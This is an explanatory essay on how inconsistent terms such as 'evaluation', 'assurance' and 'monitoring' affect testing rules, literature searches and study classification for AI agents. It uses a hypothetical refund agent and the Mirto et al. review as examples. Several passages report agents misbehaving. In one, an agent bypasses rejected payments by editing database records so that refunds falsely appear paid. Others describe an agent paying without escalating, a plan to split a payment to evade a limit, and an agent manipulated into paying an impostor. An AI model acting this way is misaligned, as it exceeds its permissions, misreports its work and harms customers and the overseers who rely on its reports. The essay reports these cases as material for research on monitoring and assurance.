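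Batarseh and colleagues complained in 2021 that terms were being used interchangeably, and accountants and engineers had separate meanings of "assurance" before that. The well-documented disagreement about agents therefore can't be the main reason why words such as "assurance" and "validation" have several meanings. But a change in what people test can make the older differences matter more. People who disagree about the word "evaluation" can still run much the same test on a single model that sorts images. With an agent that handles refunds, one person may evaluate the model, another the model with its tools, and a third the whole refund department.

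### How the choice of definition changes the test

An organisation that requires special tests for agents has to decide which systems the rule covers. For nearly every system it might use, the answer could depend on which of the definitions above it adopts.

| System | A definition that would include it | A definition that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that explains the returns policy | McKinsey's, which counts customer service chatbots as rudimentary agents | IBM's and OpenAI's, which exclude chatbots |
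| A program that pays refunds by fixed rules | The OCC's usage, which allows for a "simple rules-based agent" | LangChain's, which requires a language model |
| The refund agent | New Zealand's, which requires one system that uses tools | The European Data Protection Supervisor's, which reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents |

The label given to a system can affect whether guidance covers it. US bank guidance from April 2026 covers "models", meaning complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes fixed rules that are not based on such theories, and a footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

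Suppose the shop's bank uses three tools to handle disputed card payments. A statistical model estimates the chance of fraud, a simple program refunds every dispute under $20, and an agent reads customers' messages and decides the remaining cases. The guidance would cover only the statistical model, which the bank would generally validate before use, compare against fraud discovered later and keep monitoring. The guidance lists no such checks for the agent, which can pay out money.

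The exclusion has a limited effect because the guidance isn't enforceable for any kind of model, and it advises banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for the tools it leaves out. The accompanying bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced a forthcoming request for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that state attorneys general opposed the agencies' approach and wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction.

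The OCC's later framework for examiners does cover agentic systems and relies less on the label. Examiners can judge the risk by what would happen if the system failed, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it. Under the framework, a simple rules-based agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. By that standard, the program that refunds small disputes would deserve attention even if nobody at the bank considered it AI.

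How people define "agentic AI" also affects how they test it. If the term requires several agents, testers will naturally concentrate on the handovers between them. If one model in a loop is enough, they would probably start with the tools it can use and the limits on those tools. A system that must learn to qualify may need repeated tests over weeks, while a single round before launch could be enough if it only has to use tools.

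Osmond and Jego object that rules based on learning could force companies to reassess a system that "has not changed at all", since its model's internal values stay fixed. They overstate the point, because stored information can change an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same, as in Richard and colleagues' naval example.

Atalan, Reynolds and Jensen trace such choices to three philosophical ideas about where agency lies. Testers who think agency belongs to the technical system will favour benchmarks and technical safeguards. Those who think it depends on interaction with the surroundings will want trials in realistic conditions, as with a drone or an undersea vehicle. Those who think it arises from the relationship between the technology, people and institutions will also have to study the organisation. At the shop, testers taking the first approach would measure how often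 the agent chooses the right refund, while those taking the third might find that employees had stopped questioning its recommendations.

The CSIS brief favours the third idea for defence. It would classify each system by criteria that include its place in the workflow, what it can start without approval, how it works with people and other agents, and who answers for its actions. Suppliers would provide these details, and the buyer would choose tests to match. Although the brief calls for governments to define agentic AI, its proposal is close to the view of Tabassi and colleagues, who also want to start from what a system can do.

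Both approaches still need thresholds, since a buyer has to decide when a system requires adversarial testing or human approval. But a threshold can be based on an action the software can take, without using the word "agent". The shop could require a week of adversarial testing for any software that can pay a customer without an employee's approval. That rule would cover the refund agent and the fixed-rule program, but not the chatbot until someone connected it to the payment system.

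## How do unstable terms affect a literature search?

A testing rule can leave out the word "agent", but a literature search depends on words. A search for "monitoring" may miss a paper that uses the word "guardrail" for the same kind of check.

### How a database search works

A reviewer begins by splitting a question into ideas. For "How do people monitor agents that make payments?", the ideas are the agent, the payment and the check. The reviewer lists synonyms for each idea and joins them with the Boolean operators AND, OR and NOT. A short query might be:

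("AI agent" OR agentic) AND (payment OR refund) AND (monitoring OR "runtime verification")

To match a query, a record must contain at least one term from every OR group joined by AND. Most literature databases check only a few indexed fields, usually the title, abstract and keywords, rather than the full text. A search for payment monitors can therefore miss a paper that describes one on page nine but doesn't mention it in the abstract.

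Databases also hold different papers. *Comparing the coverage, recall, and precision of searches for 120 systematic reviews* concluded that neither Embase nor MEDLINE, two large medical databases, was enough on its own to find every paper the reviews had included.

After the search, reviewers discard most of the records based on their titles and abstracts, then read the rest in full and apply written criteria. Many also follow citations, backward through a paper's reference list and forward to later papers that cite it. This can find work that uses unexpected terms, because it doesn't depend on matching search terms. NIST's review of monitoring added some of its sources this way.

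### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of all relevant papers that a search finds. Precision is the share of the retrieved records that are relevant.

Suppose 40 papers describe live checks on payment agents. A query with "monitoring", "runtime verification" and "fraud detection" returns 200 records, of which 32 are relevant. Its recall is 32/40, or 80 per cent, and its precision is 32/200, or 16 per cent. The eight missing papers use only the term "guardrail". Adding that term to the query retrieves all eight, along with 142 irrelevant records about chatbots and road barriers. Recall rises to 100 per cent, and precision falls to 40/350, or about 11 per cent.

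A query that requires a match from each of several synonym lists misses any paper that one of the lists misses. If each of three lists covers 90 per cent of the relevant papers, and the gaps are independent, the query finds only 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of them. The experiments in *Boolean versus ranked querying for biomedical systematic reviews* also indicated that too many restrictions can remove many relevant papers.

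Literature searches often omit synonyms, even in medicine, which has an official list of subject terms and their synonyms. *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews* (Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés, 2019) checked 137 medical reviews against that list and found missing synonyms in 54 per cent of the searches and at least one error that could lower recall in 78 per cent. It did not count the papers each review missed as a result. Reviewers of research on agents have no agreed list to check against.

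A word with several meanings mainly lowers a search's precision. Matalonga, Amalfitano and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Discovery*, point out that reading through a document counts as "static testing" under one international standard, while a software testers' organisation reserves "testing" for running the software. A search for "testing" can return both, and someone then has to separate them. When the team sampled 1,506 documents about aircraft software, only 60 looked potentially relevant. But the sample came from a Google search of company documents, which would return plenty of irrelevant material under any terminology.

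Reviewers can estimate precision by reading a random sample of the results. Recall is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many relevant papers the search missed. *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (Lagisz, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends an estimate called relative recall. Reviewers collect papers they already know are relevant, then count how many the query finds.

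Few reviewers report doing this. Lagisz and colleagues examined 100 systematic reviews from 2022 and 100 review plans from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews, and found one mention of such a test in each group. Inconsistent terms for the method are part of the difficulty. The set of known papers has at least a dozen other names, including "gold standard", "validation set" and "seed studies", and people call the test evaluation, validation, testing or benchmarking.

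### From 5,187 records to 262 papers

Mirto and colleagues built their core query from three groups of terms.

| Group | Terms |
|---|---|
| Agent | agentic, LLM agent, language model agent, autonomous agent |
| Validation | validation, assurance, verification, testing, evaluation, monitoring |
| Trajectory | trajectory, tool use, multi-step, memory, stateful |

They ran versions of it on the ACM Digital Library, Scopus, Semantic Scholar and arXiv, which hosts papers that may not yet be peer reviewed. They also ran two broader queries, one on IEEE Xplore, the library of a large engineering society, and another on arXiv. These two supplied 3,559 records, more than two-thirds of the total.

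| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Records retrieved from the five databases | 5,187 |
| After removing 311 from outside January 2019 to March 2026 | 4,876 |
| After removing 109 duplicates | 4,767 |
| After one reviewer read titles and abstracts | 506 |
| After adding 49 candidates found by other routes | 555 |
| After the reviewer read the candidates in full | 262 |

IEEE Xplore returned 2,414 of the original records, arXiv 1,256, the ACM Digital Library 808, Semantic Scholar 403 and Scopus 306.

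Of the 262 papers in the final set, 248 came from the databases, which is about one in every 19 unique records. The other 14 came from citation searches and less systematic sources such as blogs, news and conversations. Judged by the reviewer's own decisions about which papers to include, the database searches had a recall of at most 95 per cent. The true figure could be much lower, because both the databases and the other sources may have missed relevant papers.

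The core list of search terms does not include "audit", "guardrail" or "red teaming". *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) describes software that checks an agent's payments as the agent makes them, but its title and abstract contain none of the six validation terms or five trajectory terms. The paper came out in September 2026, after the review's cut-off, so its absence from the review is not a mistake, but anyone who reused the core query today would miss it.

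*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025), which falls within the review's dates, has a similar problem. It proposes machine-readable rules that allow an agent's action, deny it or send it to a person. Its abstract mentions "autonomous agents" and "assurance" but has no trajectory term, so a query that required a term from every group would miss it. Mirto and colleagues used different subsets of the terms in different databases and may have found it another way.

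A reviewer can also discard a relevant paper during screening because its title uses an unfamiliar name for a check. In this search, the reviewer discarded 4,261 records at the first stage after reading only their titles. Nobody logged these decisions or had a second person screen a sample, so it is unknown how many relevant papers, if any, were lost this way.

### What changes without IEEE Xplore

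Mirto and colleagues assigned each paper a main subject, then recalculated each subject's share without the 110 papers they found only in IEEE Xplore.

| Main subject | All 262 papers | Without the 110 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 105 (40.1%) | 72 (47.4%) |
| Safety | 61 (23.3%) | 35 (23.0%) |
| Several agents working together | 47 (17.9%) | 33 (21.7%) |
| Regulation | 35 (13.4%) | 6 (3.9%) |
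| Whether evidence stays valid over time | 14 (5.3%) | 6 (3.9%) |

Behaviour is the largest subject with or without IEEE Xplore, but regulation loses 29 of its 35 papers if that database is left out. All eight papers that offered assurance cases on whether evidence stays valid over time were also found only in IEEE Xplore. A reviewer who had searched just the other four databases could have concluded that no such work existed.

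The search was partly circular. Mirto and colleagues chose their five subjects before they searched, and they wrote parts of the IEEE Xplore query to match them. That query included "drift" for validity over time, and assurance cases and safety cases for regulation and safety. The core query had no such additions. They therefore searched specifically for assurance cases in one database, found many, and counted most of them under regulation, so the 13.4 per cent partly reflects the decision to look for them there.

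The 3.9 per cent figure may not be correct either, because the queries for the other databases lacked those additions and may have missed papers on regulation. IEEE Xplore also holds a lot of research on vehicles and other safety-critical systems, where engineers have long written assurance cases. To separate the effect of the query from that of the database, someone would have to run the core query on IEEE Xplore and the broader query on the other four. Mirto and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and don't claim to have measured its effect.

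### Why so few records overlapped

Only 98 of the 4,767 unique records (2.1 per cent) came from two or more databases. This small overlap may reflect separate vocabularies across research communities, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

Differences in coverage are probably the biggest reason the databases overlapped so little. The ACM Digital Library and IEEE Xplore mainly hold their own societies' publications, so most papers in one would be missing from the other even if every author used the same words. Scopus and Semantic Scholar cover many publishers but returned few records. Even if every record found only in those two had also appeared in one of the other three databases, the overlap would have been below 14 per cent.

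The queries also differed between databases. A paper on runtime governance could match the IEEE Xplore query but not the Scopus one, which required a trajectory term. Mirto and colleagues identified duplicates by title and checked doubtful cases by hand, but a preprint renamed before publication could still count as two papers.

The study cannot separate the effect of vocabulary from these other causes. A cleaner test would use one database and change one word at a time. For example, a researcher could run the same Scopus query with "evaluation" and then with "monitoring", and count the relevant papers that only one version found.

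### A separate list for each failure

One list of synonyms may not be enough when a review covers many problems. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used Reddit posts to identify 23 ways in which agents fail the people who delegate work to them. To find out which research communities study each failure, they first processed more than 4,000 relevant papers, but they could not tell from the number of papers whether the work was scattered or came from an established community with shared terms.

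They then built a separate list for each failure. A language model suggested up to ten terms from the failure's definition, and an AI agent searched the web to test those terms and find others. They kept a term only if independent groups used it to label a topic, for example in a title, an abstract or a conference session. They kept 74 terms and dropped 233. For 15 of the 23 failures, the dropped terms included the main one the model first suggested.

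"Under-escalation" means that an agent goes ahead when it should have asked. The refund agent would commit this failure if it paid a customer $150 without passing the request to staff. The list for it has 12 terms from several fields, including:

- "adjustable autonomy", which concerns how much a system may decide for itself;
- "learning to defer", which means training a model to hand difficult cases to a person;
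- "mixed-initiative interaction", in which a person and a program can each take the lead.

These are related subjects rather than exact synonyms, so adding them to the search should raise recall but lower precision somewhat. "Mixed-initiative interaction" is also on the list for the opposite failure, over-escalation, in which an agent asks too often, so someone still has to read each paper to find out which failure it concerns.

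In one of the study's scenarios, a payment system starts rejecting a refund agent's requests after a routine change of security keys. The agent then edits refund records directly in the database, so the refunds appear to have gone through but no customer receives any money. Mittal and colleagues call this an environment adaptation failure. The closest established term they found was "plan continuation error", which a software engineer would be unlikely to think of because it comes from aviation research on crews who stick to a plan after conditions have changed.

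The literature search found no established term for three kinds of failure. For example, different papers on agents that keep running without making progress use the terms "infinite agentic loop", "semantic livelock" and "agent loops".

The 15 rejected terms are good evidence that a first list of synonyms is unreliable, although a specialist might have made better guesses than a language model working from a definition. The study didn't compare the longer lists with a single general list, so it doesn't show how much they improved recall. An author checked 98 of the 214 papers, workshops and other items the search recorded, and found that all 98 were correctly identified but four did not fit the failure they were listed under. This was a check on precision, and Mittal and colleagues say their results are almost surely incomplete.

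### A search for live checks on payment agents

Suppose a team at the shop's bank wants to find out what is known about live checks on payment agents. It should begin by describing the activity without the disputed words. The team might include any work in which a person or program examines a payment that an agent in service has proposed or just made, and can block or report it. This definition covers the payment filter and a review of the logs soon after a payment, but not the release suite.

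Next, the team should collect known papers from outside the databases it plans to search, such as from colleagues and reference lists, and note what each calls the check. The names vary a good deal:

- *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) uses "runtime verification" for software that makes sure an agent can use a customer's permission to pay only once and only in the right context. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) applies the same term to language models in general.
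- *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) uses "runtime guardrails" and "pre-execution verification" for deciding whether an agent's tool call should proceed.
- *AI-GRACE* (2026) describes "controls", including one that compares a payment with the details the client approved.
- *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) places its checks under payment authorisation and fraud detection.

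The financial press uses other terms. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reports on banks' efforts to verify who or what is spending money, and *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes checks on an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits. In *Agentic Payments* (2026), the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, uses the English phrase "agentic payments" for the whole subject.

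The team needs both the security literature and the fraud literature, because they cover different problems. Srivastava and Paul gave a widely used security scanner an agent's plan to split a payment into three to stay under a limit. The scanner scored the plan zero, although it correctly recognised an attempt to make the model ignore its restrictions. Srivastava and Paul's own fraud detectors caught only 3 per cent of cases in which a genuine seller overcharged the agent. A team that read only about security could overlook overcharging.

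The team could then run two queries, each of which leaves out one of the three ideas:

1. ("AI agent" OR "LLM agent" OR agentic) AND (payment OR refund OR purchase)
2. ("AI agent" OR "LLM agent" OR agentic) AND ("runtime verification" OR "runtime enforcement" OR "runtime monitor" OR guardrail)

The first query includes no term for the check, so it can find Srivastava and Paul's paper whatever they call their software. It would miss Mavračić's paper, whose abstract never mentions payments, but the second query would find it through "runtime enforcement". Both queries should include plurals and other word endings, which about half of the medical searches that Salvador-Oliván and colleagues sampled lacked. "Agent" alone would be too broad, since economists use it for anyone who makes a decision, including a decision to pay. But the team should also try "assistant" and "copilot", because *LLM-Based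 Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) warns that authors may use such words for similar systems.

The team can now test the queries against the papers it already knows. Suppose it has 20, and Scopus holds 16 of them. If the two queries together find 12 of those 16, their relative recall in Scopus is 75 per cent. The team reads the abstracts of the four missing papers and finds that two say "transaction" instead of "payment". Adding that word raises the figure to 14 out of 16, or 88 per cent. This slightly overstates how well the search performs because the team adjusted the query to fit these papers, so it should keep a few others aside for a final test. There is no agreed minimum for relative recall, and Lagisz and colleagues warn that small sets give imprecise estimates.

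The team should use the same two queries in every database, changing only the syntax, and record which query and which database found each paper. It should identify duplicates by title and, where there is one, by permanent identifier. Two people should screen the records by checking whether each paper fits the description of the activity, whatever term it uses, and both should read a sample of the rejected records.

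Citation chasing comes next. If it turns up a relevant paper that a database holds but the queries missed, the team should look for the missing term and run the search again, as *A systematic approach to searching* advises. The team could stop when another round adds no relevant papers. It should then publish its counts with and without each database and each query, so readers can see which findings depend on a single database or query.

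## How do they affect the sorting and counting of studies?

After finding papers, a reviewer has to sort them before counting them. The reviewer can sort them by the words the authors use or by the work the papers describe, and the two methods may give different totals. The table shows four invented papers on refund agents.

| Paper | Authors' word for the check | What the check does |
|---|---|---|
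| A | Monitoring | Blocks improper payments |
| B | Guardrail | Blocks improper payments |
| C | Monitoring | Grades a sample of past refunds |
| D | Evaluation | Grades a sample of past refunds |

Sorting the four papers by the terms they use gives two on monitoring, one on guardrails and one on evaluation. If they are sorted by activity instead, two are on blocking payments and two are on grading past refunds. A bank that wants to know how much research exists on blocking payments can use only the second count.

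Researchers often start by sorting studies by the words in them. In a method called keywording, they collect keywords from the papers and build categories from them. *Protocol for a Systematic Mapping Study on Collaborative Model-Driven Software Engineering* (2016) adopts this method to save time and to make sure the categories take every paper into account. Researchers can still split a keyword that covers two activities, but they can't tell from the keyword alone that it does.

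Mirto and colleagues sorted their 262 papers by content, with one set of categories for what a paper is meant to validate and another for the kind of evidence it contributes.

### Five dimensions and six families

The review has five main subjects, which Mirto and colleagues call dimensions. Each has its own question and typical failure. The behavioural example below is close to one in the review, and the others are invented.

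| Dimension | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Is the trajectory acceptable? | The agent follows different refund procedures for equivalent complaints |
| Safety | Does the agent stay within limits on risk? | A customer's message tricks the agent into paying an impostor |
| Temporal | Does earlier evidence still hold after a change? | The shop relies on test results from before a courier changed its website |
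| Regulatory | Can an outsider review the evidence? | Nobody can reconstruct why the agent approved a refund |
| Multi-agent | Do agents, services and people work acceptably together? | The refund agent repays a customer while a delivery agent sends a replacement |

Each paper has exactly one primary dimension, but many papers concern several, so a written codebook contains rules for choosing. Papers that measure capability or task success count as behavioural, and papers on enforcing limits during a run count as safety. A paper whose central output is an assurance case counts as regulatory, even if the case is about safety mechanisms.

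The six "approach families" describe evidence. They are benchmarks, runtime monitors, validation of cyber-physical systems (software coupled to physical equipment, such as vehicles), assurance cases, MLOps and drift management, and regulatory guidance. A paper can belong to several families. Fifteen papers fitted none, and the other 247 have 318 family tags in total. The table counts each tag under its paper's primary dimension.

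| Family | Behavioural | Safety | Temporal | Regulatory | Multi-agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 97 | 38 | 4 | 8 | 36 | 183 |
| Runtime monitors | 8 | 32 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 58 |
| Cyber-physical validation | 9 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 22 |
| Assurance cases | 0 | 3 | 8 | 20 | 0 | 31 |
| MLOps and drift | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Regulatory guidance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| All tags | 116 | 81 | 20 | 52 | 49 | 318 |
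| Papers | 105 | 61 | 14 | 35 | 47 | 262 |

Even with fixed categories, the ranking depends on whether one counts papers or tags. Multi-agent papers outnumber regulatory ones 47 to 35, but regulatory papers more often carry several tags, so regulatory work has more tags overall (52 against 49).

Some of the pattern also follows from the definitions. The codebook treats benchmark results as behavioural evidence, so it is unsurprising that 97 of the 105 behavioural papers carry the benchmark tag. Mirto and colleagues point this out themselves, both for the benchmarks and for the 32 runtime monitors among the safety papers.

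"Safety" is also ambiguous here, since it covers both functional safety, such as stopping safely after a fault, and defence against attackers. Mirto and colleagues split the 61 safety papers and found 23 on functional safety, 29 on defence against attackers and nine on both. The three assurance cases in the safety column all came from functional safety, but a reader who saw only the combined figure might wrongly assume that security researchers had contributed some.

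### Where "monitoring" goes

None of the six families is called "monitoring". Work that people call monitoring can fall under runtime monitors (58 tags) or under MLOps and drift management (11 tags). More than half of the runtime monitors are in safety papers, while drift management appears most often in temporal papers.

A reviewer who sorted by the word "monitoring" would probably merge the two into one group of up to 69 papers. This would make monitoring look well studied, but about five in six of the group's tags would come from runtime monitors. A shop that wanted to know how to track its agent over a year would find far fewer relevant papers than the total suggested. Papers on the legal duty to monitor a product after sale could end up in a third family, regulatory guidance.

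The runtime monitor family is fairly broad. In a separate table, Mirto and colleagues distinguish between observing what an agent does, detecting unusual behaviour, intervening to limit harm and restoring a safe state. They did not count the papers in each group, so the bank still can't tell how many of the 58 papers describe a monitor that could block a payment. NIST's categories of monitoring wouldn't help either, since they describe what people monitor.

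### How far two reviewers agreed

Two reviewers independently chose a primary dimension for each of the 262 papers and agreed on 226 (86.3 per cent). Some of that agreement could be chance, because each reviewer labelled about 40 per cent of the papers behavioural, and they would often have matched even if they had assigned their labels at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The formula, as *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (2026) gives it, is:

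κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 226/262 = 0.863. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by multiplying the two reviewers' shares for each dimension and adding the products. For behavioural papers, the product is 105/262 × 104/262 = 0.159.

| Dimension | Main reviewer | Second reviewer | Expected chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 105 | 104 | 0.159 |
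| Safety | 61 | 69 | 0.061 |
| Temporal | 14 | 10 | 0.002 |
| Regulatory | 35 | 32 | 0.016 |
| Multi-agent | 47 | 47 | 0.032 |
| Total | 262 | 262 | 0.271 |

Kappa is therefore (0.863 − 0.271) / (1 − 0.271) = 0.812. Chance alone would produce about 71 matches, so the reviewers could match on at most 191 more papers. They matched on 155 more, which is 81 per cent of that maximum.

Researchers disagree about how high kappa should be. *Protocol for a Systematic Mapping Study on Collaborative Model-Driven Software Engineering* requires at least 0.80; below that, the researchers must discuss and resolve every disagreement. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) sets its threshold at 0.60. The kappa for the 262 papers meets both thresholds, but only just meets the stricter one. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.75 to 0.87.

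The largest group of disagreements, 12 of the 36, was between behavioural and safety. For example, a paper might measure how often a refund agent keeps to its $100 limit when customers pressure it. The result is a success rate, which suggests behavioural, but the limit exists to contain risk, which suggests safety. The first version of the review, posted in July 2026, also described the boundaries between temporal and regulatory and between safety and multi-agent as difficult. A paper on keeping an assurance case up to date could be temporal or regulatory, and one on an attack that spreads from agent to agent could be safety or multi-agent.

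A single kappa can hide poor agreement on a small category. The main reviewer labelled 14 papers as temporal and the second reviewer used that label only ten times, so they must have disagreed on at least four of the 14. That is at least 29 per cent, whereas they disagreed on 14 per cent of all papers.

### What survives relabelling

Mirto and colleagues also tested how relabelling disputed papers would change the totals. Behavioural work remained the largest group and temporal work the smallest. Even if all 12 papers on the boundary between behavioural and safety moved to safety, behavioural work would still lead by 93 to 73. All five dimensions rank in the same order in the second reviewer's totals as in the main reviewer's.

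The temporal count is less stable, ranging from 10 to 15, so its published share of 5.3 per cent could be anywhere from 3.8 to 5.7 per cent. Temporal papers are rare in this collection, but the exact percentage is too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

One person decided which papers to include, and relabelling can't correct those earlier decisions. In *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams*, two reviewers independently checked a random sample of about 10 per cent at each stage, which takes less work than screening everything twice. For the 4,767 unique records in the search for agent papers, a second person would have had to read about 480 titles and abstracts at the first stage.

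One person also assigned the approach families, so there is no kappa for the 318 tags, including those that separate runtime monitors from drift management. Another reader might well move some papers from one of these two groups to the other. The refund shop's nightly check, for example, grades individual trajectories but can also reveal gradual change.

### Agreement about a codebook

The reviewers reached a kappa of 0.812 after the codebook had set the rules for borderline papers. This is good practice, but it means that kappa measures how consistently they applied the rules and is only limited evidence about the field's vocabulary. Two people with different ideas of what "assurance" means can still agree on every assurance case, because the codebook requires them to label it regulatory.

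*Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* shows how much coding rules can affect agreement between coders. Two coders first agreed on 76.7 per cent of 30 items for one field. Because the feature was uncommon, chance alone would have produced much of that agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.255. After the researchers amended the codebook and corrected five minor transcription errors, kappa for the field rose to 0.61, although the way other people wrote about the subject had not changed.

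Software raters also agreed more when given more guidance. In the July version of their review, Mirto and colleagues had four small language models classify the papers. Agreement among the models, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a related statistic for more than two raters), rose from 0.559 without worked examples to 0.665 with them.

The strongest reason for caution comes from comparing the two versions of the review. The July version covered 257 papers. Mirto and colleagues froze the codebook before classifying the full set, and they reported a kappa of 0.759 and a worst-case range for each dimension, based on eight disputed papers. The figures above come from the October version, which covers 262 papers.

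| Dimension | July count | July worst-case range | October count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 71 | 70–72 | 105 |
| Safety | 42 | 40–45 | 61 |
| Temporal | 62 | 61–63 | 14 |
| Regulatory | 32 | 30–33 | 35 |
| Multi-agent | 50 | 48–52 | 47 |

Temporal work went from the second-largest group to the smallest in just over two months. Five extra papers can't explain a fall of 48, so either many of the papers were different, many of the same papers were relabelled, or both. The October count is far outside July's range because that range allowed only for disagreements between people applying the same rules to the same papers. The October range of 10 to 15 has the same limitation.

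There is stronger support for behavioural work being the largest group, which holds in both versions, than for temporal work being the smallest. The reviewers agreed well both times, so high agreement doesn't show which version is right.

Separate teams can differ in the same way. *On the Reliability of Mapping Studies in Software Engineering*, by Wohlin, Runeson and colleagues, compares two published mapping studies of software product line testing. The studies differed considerably in which papers they included and how they classified them. The paper concludes that the reliability of mapping studies should not be taken for granted.

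None of this measures how much confusion the words themselves cause. To measure it, researchers could ask two people to sort the same papers using only their own understanding of "assurance", "evaluation" and "monitoring", then compare the result with a second round that used a codebook. Low agreement in the first round would be evidence that the vocabulary is unclear, unless the papers' subjects were hard to separate for some other reason.

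### Does an empty cell mean missing work?

Readers of a mapping study often look for empty cells to find what nobody has studied. In the October table, no behavioural paper carries the assurance-case tag, but someone may still have built a structured argument that an agent does its job properly.

A cell's count is easier to interpret when compared with the number of tags expected if families and dimensions were unrelated. That number is the family's total tags multiplied by the dimension's share of the 262 papers. For behavioural assurance cases, it is 31 × 105/262, or about 12.

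| Cell | Tags found | Tags expected |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural, assurance cases | 0 | 12.4 |
| Multi-agent, assurance cases | 0 | 5.6 |
| Multi-agent, MLOps and drift | 0 | 2.0 |
| Temporal, benchmarks | 4 | 9.8 |
| Regulatory, runtime monitors | 6 | 7.7 |
| Temporal, cyber-physical validation | 1 | 1.2 |

Chance could easily explain the empty cell for multi-agent drift management, which would occur about 11 per cent of the time. Mirto and colleagues base their proposals for new research on the last three cells. Two of these contain about as many tags as expected, and they look sparse mainly because the collection has few temporal papers, regulatory papers or cyber-physical studies. The proposals may still be good, but those two cells add little support for them beyond the small totals.

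The codebook can explain the lack of behavioural assurance cases, which isn't plausibly due to chance. If the refund shop's engineers published an argument that their agent treats equivalent complaints alike, supported by the release suite and the weekly log reviews, their claim would be about behaviour. But a reviewer following the codebook would label the paper regulatory because its central output is an assurance case, and the behavioural cell would stay empty. Mirto and colleagues say that the cell is empty largely because of how they coded the papers, and they don't use it as evidence of a gap.

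The July version had four tags in this cell. In that version, a paper could also count under its secondary dimensions, so an assurance case labelled regulatory could also appear in the behavioural column. The October version records secondary dimensions but leaves them out of the table. This difference may explain the four tags, although the papers and labels changed too.

The coding rule probably isn't the whole explanation. Eight assurance-case papers are in the temporal column and three are in the safety column, so a paper with an assurance case could evidently be placed outside the regulatory column. None are in the behavioural column, so there may also be a real shortage of behavioural assurance-case papers.

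The work could also exist under another name. A benchmark paper might claim that an agent is fit for a particular job, state its assumptions and explain why the scores support the claim, without using the words "assurance case". A reviewer would tag it as a benchmark and might not think to add the assurance tag.

Mirto and colleagues have published their codebook and coding sheets, so a reader could start checking these explanations without a new search. The quickest check is to count how many of the 31 assurance-case papers have behavioural as a secondary dimension. Two people could then read all 31, note each paper's main claim and decide whether it concerns how well an agent does its task. If several do, the table hides existing work.

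The same two people should read the 97 behavioural papers with the benchmark tag and look for an argument that connects evidence to a claim, whatever it is called. If they find such arguments, the work exists under another name. If neither reading turns up anything, the gap is probably real within this collection. They would still need to search the other four databases for "assurance cases" before saying that nobody has done the work, because only the IEEE Xplore query included that term.

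## What shared definitions have official bodies proposed?

Government agencies and standards bodies have tried to define terms like "assurance case" for everyone who checks AI systems, whereas a codebook defines them only for the people who use it. NIST considers agreement on basic terminology essential for different technical approaches and evaluation methods to work together. Its most detailed attempt at shared definitions is the July 2025 outline for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The 17-page outline isn't yet the text of a standard, but it defines all four words and explains how they are related.

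### Goals and methods

Evaluation is the general concept in the outline, and it means determining how far something meets a set of criteria. NIST lets the evaluator use numbers, descriptions or both, but requires the criteria and methods to be defined and documented. For example, a company is doing an evaluation when it compares software vendors to find the best one for its needs.

Verification evaluates a system against a specification, and validation evaluates it against an intended use. Testing is measurement by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure, and is one of many methods of evaluation.

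Verification and validation are goals and testing is a method, so they can combine in several ways. The table shows how this applies to the refund shop.

| Goal | By testing | By another method |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Run 300 requests written from the refund policy | Prove that the payment filter never releases more than $100 without approval |
| Validation | Run 300 requests based on old complaints | Interview customers whose refunds the agent refused |

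This removes some of the overlap in the names the shop's teams gave the release suite. In NIST's terms, the names can all describe the same activity, an evaluation carried out by testing for the purpose of validation. A regulator who read that description would probably not count the same 300 runs three times.

The definitions also affect who can verify or validate a system. Validating a system requires knowledge of its particular use and of the organisation that will use it. NIST points out that model developers seldom know how resellers and end users will apply a model, while end users lack the developers' technical knowledge. The developer of the refund agent's underlying model could therefore verify the model against a specification, but couldn't validate the agent for the shop without learning a good deal about the shop's customers and policy.

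Defence testers use "testing" to mean producing data and "evaluation" to mean judging those data. NIST instead describes testing as a method of evaluation, which could suggest that running the release suite is already an evaluation. The two usages are compatible if a test becomes a complete evaluation only once someone compares the result with a criterion. NIST's definition of evaluation implies this, but the outline doesn't state it explicitly.

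### Is there evaluation outside TEVV?

NIST invited comments on the outline until 12 September 2025. Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models and datasets, replied that AI evaluation is not limited to TEVV. It listed other kinds: benchmarking, safety evaluations, exploratory testing, studies of real-world impact and the measurement of underlying abilities. It asked NIST to explain how TEVV relates to them.

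Much of this disagreement is about names. Under NIST's definition, a benchmark run, a safety evaluation and an impact study can all be evaluations, and the outline describes an evaluation that starts with user interviews and continues with benchmarking. TEVV is a narrow category only if one takes it to cover less than testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

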